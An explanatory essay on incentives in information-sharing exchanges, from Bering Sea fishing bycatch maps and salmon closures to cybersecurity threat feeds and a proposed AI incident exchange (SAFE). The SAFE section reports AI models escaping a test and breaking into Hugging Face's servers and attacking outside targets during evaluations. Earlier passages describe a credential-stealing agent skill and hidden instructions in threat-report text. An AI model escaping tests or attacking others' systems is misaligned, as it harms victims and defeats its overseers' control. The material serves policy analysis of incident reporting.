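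Suppose twenty boats share a limit on halibut. One of them can leave a spot full of halibut, which costs it $2,000 in lost fishing time but avoids catching a tonne of halibut. The fleet can then fish longer and catch another $10,000 of flatfish, or $500 per boat. The fleet gains $8,000 overall, but the boat that moved loses $1,500. As in the earlier free-riding example, each boat does best if it stays put while the others move.

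Telling other boats about the halibut loses a captain much less than moving, though it may also reveal a good place to catch flatfish.

### From an observer's record to a map

*Bioeconomic Modeling of the Spatial/Strategic Interactions of Fishermen and Regulators* (Abbott and Wilen, 2006) describes how the exchange began. By 1995, many captains were tired of losing money to early closures. Those fishing for rock sole, another flatfish, hired Sea State, and the yellowfin sole boats joined later that season.

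The information comes from federal observers, who travel on the boats and record what the nets bring up. In the early 2000s, boats longer than 125 feet carried observers every day, and shorter ones carried them on 30% of days. Sea State received their data in Seattle, estimated the bycatch in hauls the observers had not sampled, and sent each member a map by fax or computer. The map showed each boat's bycatch rate and its position to within about a nautical mile. Members received maps weekly, and often more frequently as the season went on.

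From the early 2000s, members also received a list of each boat's weekly bycatch rate, so they could put pressure on the boats with the highest rates. Unlike NASA, Sea State could name boats without losing reports, because a captain who disliked the list could not stop the observer from recording the catch.

### Halibut avoidance as the limit approached

In *Common property, information, and cooperation* (2009), Haynie, Hicks and Schnier studied whether boats acted on this information. They concluded that "conditionally cooperative" behaviour, meaning cooperation that depends on what others do, was common among flatfish boats but weakened as the bycatch limit tightened. Their companion report, *An Empirical Investigation of the Intra-seasonal Utilization of Spatial Bycatch Information*, gives results for each fishery.

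The researchers used observers' records from 2000 to 2004, including about 45,000 hauls by boats that caught and processed flatfish. They divided the sea into cells half a degree of latitude by one degree of longitude and asked what made a boat choose one cell over the others for its next haul. Each cell j received a score, v, based on its distance from the boat, the revenue other boats had recently earned there, and its recent halibut rate. The model assumes that a boat picks cell j with probability

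e^(vⱼ) / (the sum of e^(vₖ) over all cells k).

If one cell scores 1 point lower than another, a boat picks it about 37% as often. The researchers then estimated how strongly the halibut rate affected the score at three stages, defined by how much of the halibut limit was left. They let this effect vary between voyages, which makes the model a "mixed logit".

The table shows the average effect. A more negative number means stronger avoidance, and an asterisk marks estimates that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The first stage ended when 60% of the limit remained for yellowfin sole and 50% for other flatfish. The last stage began when 30% remained for yellowfin sole. For other flatfish, it began only when the boats had used up their allowance and were fishing on halibut allowance that other fisheries had not used.

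| Fishery and years | First stage | Middle stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other flatfish, tight limit | −3.7 | −1.9* | 5.8* |
| Other flatfish, looser limit | −18.1 | −15.6 | −13.5 |
| Yellowfin sole, tight limit | −5.5 | −14.4 | −13.3 |
| Yellowfin sole, looser limit | −17.3 | −18.2 | −14.9 |

The results for other flatfish fit the paper's conclusion. In years with a tight limit, boats avoided halibut at first and then, on average, stopped. The results for yellowfin sole fit it less well, because in tight years boats avoided high halibut rates more in the last stage than in the first. When the researchers used the amount of halibut instead of the rate, avoidance was slightly weaker at the end than at the start. The companion report also concludes that avoidance declined among cod boats, but its estimates show that cod boats delivering to shore avoided halibut almost three times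 as strongly near the end as at the start.

Avoidance was generally stronger in years with a looser limit. A tight limit may discourage cooperation, but the causation could also be reversed, since a fleet that avoids halibut is less likely to reach its limit.

Cooperation is likely to weaken near a closure. A boat that saves halibut in the first week can hope for a longer season, but in the last week other boats may use up whatever it saves. Others also have little time left to reward or punish it. The maps may have made matters worse. In the last stage of tight years, boats favoured places with high halibut rates on about half of their voyages for other flatfish. Haynie and colleagues suggest that some captains were using the bycatch information to find flatfish, which gather in the same places.

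### Whether the maps made the difference

The study cannot show that the maps caused boats to avoid halibut, because Sea State's members made over 99% of these flatfish hauls, leaving no group without maps for comparison. Captains could also have learned from their own nets where the halibut were.

Abbott and Wilen compared members with boats that had not joined. In the rock sole fishery, they found that shared information and pressure from other members more than doubled boats' response to places with high crab bycatch. In the yellowfin sole fishery, members were no better than non-members at avoiding halibut, and boats caught more of it as the season went on.

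Supporters of the programme had claimed more, including a sevenfold fall in red king crab bycatch in the rock sole fishery within a year. Critics replied that the government had closed a large area with a lot of crab at the same time. Halibut bycatch rose as crab bycatch fell, and the yellowfin sole fleet went further over its halibut limit after joining than before. One possible explanation is that four boats refused to take part, and another is that there were unusually many young halibut. So there is fairly good evidence that the exchange helped boats avoid crab, but not that it solved the halibut problem.

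### From advice to closed areas

The boats that catch pollock, a white fish used in fish fingers and imitation crab, went further and gave Sea State the power to close areas. They faced no limit on chum salmon that could end their season, and most of the harm from catching chum falls on people who fish for it elsewhere, including Indigenous communities along Alaska's rivers. The pollock boats had a different reason to cooperate. The government had been closing a large fixed area to protect salmon, and from 2006 it exempted boats that joined the industry's own scheme. Haflinger and Gruver explain in *Rolling Hot Spot Closure Areas in the Bering Sea Walleye Pollock Fishery* that boats forced out of the fixed area had often found more salmon outside it than inside.

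The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Bering Sea Chum Salmon PSC Management Measures* (2012), an assessment by the body that recommends fishing rules for federal waters off Alaska, describes the contract between the fleet's cooperatives. Together with the assessment's appendices, it shows how the scheme worked at the time:

1. Observers counted the salmon, and satellite tracking showed where each boat had fished.
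2. Twice a week, Sea State chose areas with high recent bycatch and announced their closure about 30 hours in advance.
3. It compared each cooperative's bycatch rate with a base rate. Boats in the best cooperatives could still fish in the closed areas, those in the middle group had to stay out for part of the week, and those in the worst group had to stay out all week.
4. Boats that broke the rules, as shown by the satellite records, faced substantial penalties under the contract.

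The closures were needed because information alone had not been enough. According to the council's *Chum salmon stock status overview*, published with the assessment, some boats had much higher chum rates than others, partly because they chose to fish where recent hauls had contained a lot of salmon. These boats belonged to an exchange that provided accurate and timely warnings, and their own catches helped warn the other boats, but they ignored the warnings themselves.

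Being allowed to fish in closed areas was a weak reward. Boats delivering to shore made only about 4% of their hauls there, and no one fished in many of the closed areas, even when some cooperatives were allowed to. Cooperatives were also grouped by their average, so a boat with a poor record could benefit from its partners' good ones. The industry later proposed applying the closures to individual boats.

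### How much salmon the closures saved

Total catches are weak evidence of whether the closures worked. The pollock fleet caught 704,552 chum in 2005 and 13,222 in 2010, though the closures operated in both years. Haynie points out in *The Evolution and Integration of Approaches to Mitigate Chinook Salmon Bycatch* that a low catch may mean that boats avoided salmon or that there were few salmon to catch.

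The council's analysts therefore compared catch rates in the one to three days before and after each closure between 2003 and 2011, allowing for differences between boats and between closures. Chum bycatch across the whole fleet fell by about 9% on average, and by 18% for closures in June to August. When the analysts repeated the comparison as if the closures had started a day or two earlier or later, the drop disappeared, which suggests the closures caused it.

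They also simulated closures using records from 1993 to 2000, before the scheme existed. The closures would have reduced chum bycatch by an estimated 14.5% and bycatch of Chinook, a more valuable salmon, by about 10%, while moving 7% of the pollock catch elsewhere. The simulation assumed that displaced boats would then catch salmon at the average rate, but actual displaced boats caught them at 1.5 to 2.2 times that rate, so the true reductions may have been smaller. The estimated reductions also shrank steadily as the information used to set the closures got older.

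Haflinger, who ran Sea State, and Gruver give much higher figures for 2006. They estimate that closures reduced the displaced boats' catch of chum and other non-Chinook salmon by 64%, and their catch of Chinook by 20%. The council's analysts warn against this kind of estimate because areas close after unusually large salmon catches, and catches would usually fall afterward even without a closure.

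Suppose a boat catches 100 salmon on one day in ten and 10 on all other days, purely by chance, so it averages 19 a day. If Sea State moves the boat after each bad day to a place where the odds are the same, its average catch the next day will be 81% lower than on the bad day, even though the move saved no salmon.

The estimates also cover different groups of boats. In 2006, boats delivering to shore caught about 19% of their chum in the areas that were about to close. If the closures prevented 64% of that, these boats' total chum bycatch would have fallen by about 12%, close to the council's estimates for the whole fleet. The closures probably saved salmon, but a fleet that read only the figure for displaced boats would greatly overestimate their effect.

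### Why dishonesty was a smaller problem

In the scheme for sharing suspicions between banks, each bank could understate what it knew. A fishing captain has a similar motive to hide a bad haul, because reporting it might close a favourite area or put the boat high on the list. But the captain does not write the report, and Sea State does not compete for fish, so the exchange does not need to pay captains for honesty or compare one boat's reports with another's.

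Third-party measurement leaves some gaps. When observers were on smaller boats for only 30% of days, a captain could fish more carefully on those days. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Information Sheet for the Bering Sea Chum Salmon Bycatch Action* (2026) describes fuller coverage of the pollock fleet, with every trip monitored and every salmon counted. Even an honest count can mislead, because the salmon total for boats delivering to shore covers a whole trip, and spreading it over all the trip's hauls can make a place with few salmon look like one with many.

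Captains also sometimes contact Sea State directly when they see a lot of salmon. These warnings arrive sooner than the official data, and the later count can show whether they were true.

Software that records which tools an AI agent installs could do part of an observer's job. The software would have more trouble recognising the hazard, because a malicious tool may look like any other, whereas an observer can identify a salmon on sight.

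### Dividing the limit

In the example of the twenty boats, moving away from the halibut costs a boat $2,000 and brings it only $500. If each boat instead has its own share of the limit and has to stop fishing only when that share is gone, the whole $10,000 goes to the boat that saves the halibut, so moving leaves it $8,000 better off. It also has a reason to read the maps until the last day of the season, because other boats can no longer use up what it saves.

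The flatfish fleet made a change of this kind in 2008. Abbott and Haynie explain in *Assessing the Short-Run Impacts of Cooperatives for the Reduction of Bycatch* that most boats joined cooperatives, which received their own shares of the main target species and exclusive rights to catch set amounts of halibut and crab. Reimer and co-authors compared a trawl fishery's catches before and after it moved from shared limits to a cooperative, and found a substantial shift from bycatch towards valuable fish. The boats did this by choosing more carefully where to fish and by fishing less at night. They evidently could have avoided more bycatch under the shared limits, but didn't have enough reason to.

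It is hard to say how much of such an improvement comes from dividing the bycatch limit, because in 2008 the boats also gained secure shares of the fish they wanted. They no longer had to race each other for those fish, so they had more time to move.

A boat with its own small limit also faces a bigger risk, since one unlucky haul could end its season. Boats can insure each other by pooling their limits, but then each again bears only part of the loss from its own carelessness. *Bycatch Quotas, Risk Pools, and Cooperation in the Pacific Whiting Fishery* argues that such pools may need to monitor their members and enforce good practice, and may benefit from charging riskier boats more.

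The pollock fleet has had a firm limit on Chinook salmon since 2011, which cooperatives can divide among their boats. The limit has little effect when salmon are scarce and most need protection, so the fleet also has contracts that reward boats for avoiding Chinook even when their catch is well below the limit. Stram and Ianelli (2015), in *Evaluating the efficacy of salmon bycatch measures using fishery-dependent data*, found that bycatch appeared to decrease under these rules, but could not establish how well the rules worked for individual boats.

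In February 2026, the council also voted to recommend a cap of 45,000 chum salmon from Western Alaska, where salmon runs have collapsed. About four fifths of the chum the fleet catches come from elsewhere, mostly Russian and Asian hatcheries, so boats would need genetic data to know which places to avoid. Arctic Focus' *With Western Alaska salmon runs weak, managers set limits* (2026) reports that tribal representatives welcomed the decision as a start but wanted a lower cap over a wider area.

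If the US government approves the cap, it should take effect in 2028. Four sectors of the fleet will share it, and a sector that uses up its share will have to stay out of half of the main migration corridor until the end of August. Each boat will still bear only part of the loss it causes its sector, so the contracts between boats will remain important.

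## Exchanges of computer-security warnings, and their extension to AI agents

Companies whose computers face the same attackers have shared warnings for decades. In 1998, the US government began encouraging industries to set up exchanges for this purpose. Outsiders usually can't see who has attacked a company, so these exchanges depend on what their members choose to send, as an exchange between AI agents would.

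### What members share and how machines read it

The most common reports are "indicators", facts that software can look for in its own records. An indicator may be the internet address an attack came from, the web address of a malicious program, or the program's fingerprint, a number calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, but changing a single character produces a different one. A computer can therefore recognise a known password-stealing program without analysing what it does, but an attacker can avoid recognition by making a trivial edit to the file.

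Reports of attack methods stay useful for longer. The attacker could have reworded the malicious weather skill and rented a new server within minutes, but the skill would still have read the file of access keys and sent the contents to an outsider. But a computer can't match a description as easily as a number, so an analyst usually has to turn the description into a detection rule first.

Many exchanges use two technical standards, STIX for writing reports and TAXII for requesting and sending them between computers. A STIX entry for the weather skill would have fields for the fingerprint, the date from which the warning applies, and the sender's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. A member's software can fetch new entries every few minutes and pass them to a scanner, which blocks the skill before anyone has read the warning.

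A false warning can take effect just as automatically, because the standards check a report's format but not whether it is true. STIX entries can also include free text, which could contain hidden instructions that an AI agent would read. A scanner that compares only fingerprints would ignore them.

### Why members may spend less on their own security

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed that companies in an exchange have reason to cut their own security spending, because they can rely partly on what others discover.

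Suppose two similar companies can each buy protection against attacks at a cost of 1 per unit. A company with z units expects to lose 100/(1 + z) to attacks. Working alone, it does best to buy 9 units. It then expects to lose 10, for a total cost of 19.

If the companies now share what they learn, so that half of each one's protection also helps the other, each can buy 6 units and still have 6 + 3 = 9 units of protection, while its total falls to 16. Neither wants to buy more, because another unit would reduce its expected loss by only 0.91. Both would do better if each bought about 7.5 units, lowering each one's total to 15.7, but each ignores the benefit to the other.

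A company can gain by staying silent even if reporting takes no work. If it receives reports but sends none, the other company has to buy all 9 units of protection itself, and half of that protection helps the silent company. The silent company then needs to buy only 4.5 units and pays 14.5 in total, while the other pays 19. If both stay silent, each pays 19. Gordon and co-authors concluded that sharing can benefit everyone but needs some incentive to prevent this free-riding. In the example, the threat of expulsion would be enough to make companies share, since a company pays 19 outside the exchange and 16 inside it. But the threat would not make them raise their spending from 6 units to 7.5.

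Protection stays the same in this example, but it can rise or fall in the general model. The operator of an AI agent could face the same choice. If its agent receives warnings about malicious tools, the operator may stop paying for the agent to inspect each tool's code, and fewer agents will then discover malicious tools that nobody has reported.

### When sharing pays competitors

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added customers and prices to the analysis. In their model, better security attracts customers, and a report helps both the sender and a rival. But the sender may lose business if the report reveals that attackers broke in.

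Suppose a bank tells a rival how thieves got into its systems, and the bank loses 2 units of business because of news of the theft. The rival blocks the same attack, and customers of both banks become more willing to bank online. If this extra trust is worth 3 units to each bank, the sender gains 1 overall. If it is worth only 1, the sender loses 1 and would rather keep quiet.

Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing is more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes, partly because better security reduces the pressure to compete on price. Competition discourages honest sharing in the money-laundering model of Ni, Zheng and Birge, but that model makes different assumptions about customers. People want a bank that thieves can't break into, but some will leave a bank that delays their payments while it looks for criminals. Warnings about password-stealing tools are closer to Gal-Or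 and Ghose's case, because an operator's customers also want their passwords to be safe.

The two security models also differ on spending. Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing and security investment reinforce each other, whereas Gordon and co-authors found that companies spend less when they share. The effect may depend on the kind of report. A tool's fingerprint saves the receiver from reading that tool's code, while a description of a new attack method makes inspections more productive because the receiver knows what to look for.

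### Legal protection without a duty to report

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to remove reasons for companies to stay silent about threats, but it doesn't require them to report. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) explains that the Act protects companies from liability if they follow its procedures. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat. The Act also protects this kind of sharing from antitrust law, which might otherwise discourage competitors from cooperating.

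The legal protection covers the report but not the incident behind it. Customers can't sue a company for sharing the address of the server used to steal their passwords, but they can still sue it for failing to prevent the theft. This protection is narrower than the waiver for pilots who report to NASA, which can remove the penalty for the mistake itself.

The Act covers threats to the security of computer systems, so it would probably apply to a warning about a skill that steals passwords, but not to a warning about one that merely gives wrong answers.

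In 2016, the Department of Homeland Security set up a free feed under the Act called Automated Indicator Sharing. Its members, which include companies, government agencies and other exchanges, can receive indicators without sending any. The table's figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the department's Office of Inspector General of the feed and of CISA, the agency that runs it. The last column also includes defensive measures, such as rules for blocking an attack.

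| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of indicators depended mainly on one or two large contributors, and it collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because a security company joined and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections. The company supplied 83% of the collection for federal agencies and 89% of the collection for all participants. All the other participants supplied roughly 1.5 million in total, not much more than the total for 2023. If the company sent the same indicators to both collections, the 2024 total counts them twice.

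The feed costs about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in both years, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to $1.20 in 2024. One new member was responsible for nearly all of that drop, but an official who judged the feed by its cost per indicator would see a great improvement.

The auditors blame the loss of participants partly on CISA's failure to recruit new ones. But neither a fee nor a lack of legal protection explains why existing participants left, because the feed was free and the Act was in force throughout the decline. Some may have found the indicators too low in quality to be worth processing. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the number of indicators had grown but that CISA had made only limited progress on their quality. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the audit as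 finding that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

Participants interviewed for the 2025 audit called the feed useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors contacted for their views responded, and none of the 10 were federal agencies. Members that had stopped paying attention to the feed were probably less likely to respond. Two of the seven federal bodies with duties under the Act, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, did not use the feed to receive indicators in 2023 and 2024.

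Recipients may also have trouble judging the source, because CISA must get a company's consent before it reveals the company's identity to other federal bodies. This protects a company that has suffered an attack, but makes it harder for recipients to give more weight to reliable senders.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that one renewal moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. According to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, the Act has lapsed a few times in the past two years, and a spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it again.

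*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035. The Trump administration also wants a multi-year renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech.

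Reports that a company sent before a lapse keep their protection, but the company can't count on the same protection for warnings it sends during the lapse, so its lawyers may tell it to wait. A lapse is especially awkward for automatic sharing, because someone has to decide whether to switch it off. CISA told the auditors that it had no immediate plans to close the feed even if the Act expired.

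### Members that must contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a non-profit association of security companies, many of which compete for customers. Unlike the government feed, it requires every member to contribute. In its early years, each member had to send at least 1,000 malicious programs a day that VirusTotal, the file-scanning service, had not seen in the previous 48 hours. Members therefore could not meet the requirement with files that everyone already had.

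The alliance later began awarding points for submissions and set a minimum score. An indicator earns more points if it comes with context, such as the stage of an attack at which it appears. Members can also see who sent each report, so a company that sends false or useless reports risks its reputation among its peers.

Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, describes membership in the alliance from the viewpoint of Trinity Cyber, which sends several thousand indicators a week. Members also share research with one another before publishing it, so the others have time to prepare. Brown thinks the most useful results come when a team connects another team's finding to something it has seen itself. This fits the idea that reports of methods make a company's own work more productive. But Brown's company helps guide the alliance, and the article appeared on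 the alliance's website, so it is not an independent assessment.

A minimum score deals with members that send nothing, but it can reward members that send a lot of low-effort material. Suppose a member needs 1,000 points a week. A bare internet address earns 1 point and takes almost no work, while a careful account of an attack earns 20 points and takes an analyst an hour. The member can send 1,000 addresses straight from its computers or spend 50 hours writing accounts. Giving more points for context helps only if the extra points make up for the extra work.

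The alliance could limit this by giving points only to the first member that reports an indicator, and by taking points away when other members show that a report is wrong. It could also give points when others use a report, though members might then agree to use one another's reports. The problem is easier for the alliance because its members are security companies, whose customers already pay them to look for threats, so it mainly has to get them to share. The operators of AI agents, however, may have no one looking for threats.

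### Machines that report automatically

CrowdSec, a French company, gives away software that monitors a server's logs for signs of attack, such as hundreds of wrong passwords from one address. The software can block the address and automatically send CrowdSec a short report with the address, the type of attack and the time. The logs stay on the server. In return, CrowdSec sends the server a list of addresses to block.

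One machine's report isn't enough to put an address on CrowdSec's list. CrowdSec gives each machine a trust rank that starts low and rises as its reports prove consistent and accurate. It also looks for agreement between machines on different networks, which makes it harder for one attacker with many fake identities to get an innocent address blocked. CrowdSec can also compare members' reports with what its decoy servers record. These servers have no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to log in to one is probably an attacker.

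Free users whose machines report regularly get the community list, while other free users get a shorter one. Paying customers get a fuller list whether or not they contribute. But the rule doesn't distinguish free-riders from users whose servers are rarely attacked, so both may get the shorter list.

CrowdSec's method suits attacks that hit many machines. If an address tries to break into 10,000 servers and 1% of them run the software, 100 machines can report it within hours. Mistakes do less harm if blocklist entries expire, because an innocent person who later gets a blocked address will not stay blocked for long.

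AI agents could report malicious tools in a similar way. The software that controls an agent could send the tool's fingerprint whenever it stopped the tool from reading a password file. Confirming such reports would take longer than waiting for an attack on a decoy server, because someone would have to read the suspicious tool's code or run it in isolation. There might also be no second report to compare if only one agent in a thousand opened the code.

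The table compares how the three exchanges treat the main problems.

| Problem | US government feed | Cyber Threat Alliance | CrowdSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members that only receive | They get the same feed as contributors | They fall short of the minimum score | They get a shorter list, unless they pay |
| False reports | Recipients may not know who sent them | Members know who sent them | CrowdSec weighs each machine's record and compares reports with its decoys |
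| Bulk reports of little value | They make the feed look more successful | They earn fewer points each, but can add up | Repeated reports from one machine carry little weight |

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

These exchanges mostly share facts about attackers, but an AI agent can also cause an incident itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during evaluations. On 4 August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations formed in late July, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for such cases.

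The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) points out that companies often investigate incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves. It cites NASA's aviation reporting system as an example of how an industry can learn from confidential reports. Staff from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of the proposal.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the main terms of the draft. A member would have to report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the probing was unauthorised. Members would also have to report some near misses. A mistaken belief that the target was part of a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting, which matters because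 agents in safety tests often encounter simulated targets.

Members would have to keep a record of the agent's instructions, actions and permissions, and of the tools it used. The draft also sets deadlines, one of which comes from Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
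| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Reports what it has done to fix the problem |

SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. They might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies' software could use directly. The draft proposes independent governance, so that no single company controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

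In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says existing exchanges are not enough, because when an agent misuses access it should never have had, there may be no faulty program to repair and no fingerprint to match. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it.

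The draft is less suited to urgent warnings about hazards that agents encounter. An operator that discovers an incident on a Friday would have until the following Thursday to report it to SAFE. By then, thousands of agents could have installed the same malicious tool. An agent that reads a tool's code and refuses to install it may not have caused a reportable incident. SAFE could help companies prevent repeated failures, but agents would still need something like CrowdSec's list to avoid known malicious tools.

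### What companies would gain by reporting to SAFE

SAFE would offer its members confidentiality and lessons from other companies' incidents, but the draft gives them no special legal protection. In the earlier example, a pilot who entered restricted airspace and had confidentiality but no waiver neither gained nor lost by reporting. A company could be worse off than that pilot, because a report might help customers prove a case against it, and SAFE would expect it to publish accounts of some incidents itself.

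The 2015 Act might cover parts of a report, such as the method an agent used to break into a system, but it would not stop the system's owner from suing over the break-in. To qualify for the Act's protection, a company would have to remove unrelated personal information, which could take a lot of work if the agent's records include customers' messages. The records could also reveal how to attack the company, so SAFE's archive would need strong protection against theft.

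Julien Soriano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the company had met very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. Security companies have experience of sharing, but Nvidia helped write the proposal, and organisations that object may stay out. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance. So under the draft, the developers whose models caused the July incidents would have had no duty to report them. Hugging Face, a victim and a member, could still have done so, and both developers disclosed their incidents publicly without SAFE.

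Companies outside the alliance could still free-ride by sending no reports and using any recommendations and tests that SAFE published. This may be worth accepting, because making those companies' agents safer also protects members whose systems the agents might attack. Members could also report less than they knew, and SAFE would find this hard to detect unless a victim or another member reported the same incident.

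SAFE is still a proposal. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's main web page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments. There are no reports yet to show whether companies would meet the deadlines or admit embarrassing failures.

### Other proposals for sharing AI incidents

The US government has also planned an exchange for AI security, usually called the AI-ISAC. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House assigned Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the national cyber director's office to set it up, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the exchange but knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

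CISA (2025) published a playbook for companies to share AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. It explains how shared information is protected and what CISA will do with it. Like the automated feed, the process is voluntary, so it gives companies little new reason to report.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are missing from the SAFE alliance, helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI models. In an issue brief, the forum distinguishes information sharing from other kinds of reporting, such as duties triggered by a particular event. It defines information sharing as something companies do before anything has gone wrong, with each expecting to learn from the others. The forum argues that confusing this with other reporting could damage the trust on which voluntary sharing depends.

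SAFE would combine required reports of certain incidents with an exchange of lessons from near misses. A company might then describe a near miss cautiously, in case it later turned out to be a reportable incident. Separate channels could reduce this worry, but analysts would have to compare reports from both to see that an attack that nearly succeeded at one company had succeeded at another.

### Whether agents or their operators would report

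Under SAFE, reports would come from organisations, not agents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can record everything the agent does. Investigators would rely on that record instead of asking the agent for its account. The fishing exchange similarly relies on observers instead of captains.

A record helps only if someone examines it. One of SAFE's duties applies when an agent continues after its operator suspects that something is wrong, so an operator that never looks at the records may never trigger that duty. Fining only the agents that saw an unsafe task would leave the same loophole. SAFE could require members to check their agents' records regularly, but that would add to the obligations of companies that volunteered to join.

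An agent could alert its operator as soon as it noticed a problem. The operator could then check the evidence, remove private information and decide whether to file a report. This would catch some false alarms, but it would also let an operator suppress an embarrassing report. If the agent could report directly to SAFE, the operator couldn't suppress the report so easily, but an attacker who tricked the agent could use that channel to send false accusations or steal the operator's secrets.

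Agents could report simple hazards without waiting for a person, using reports limited to a few fixed fields, like those CrowdSec's machines send. Operators could handle the longer accounts of what went wrong.
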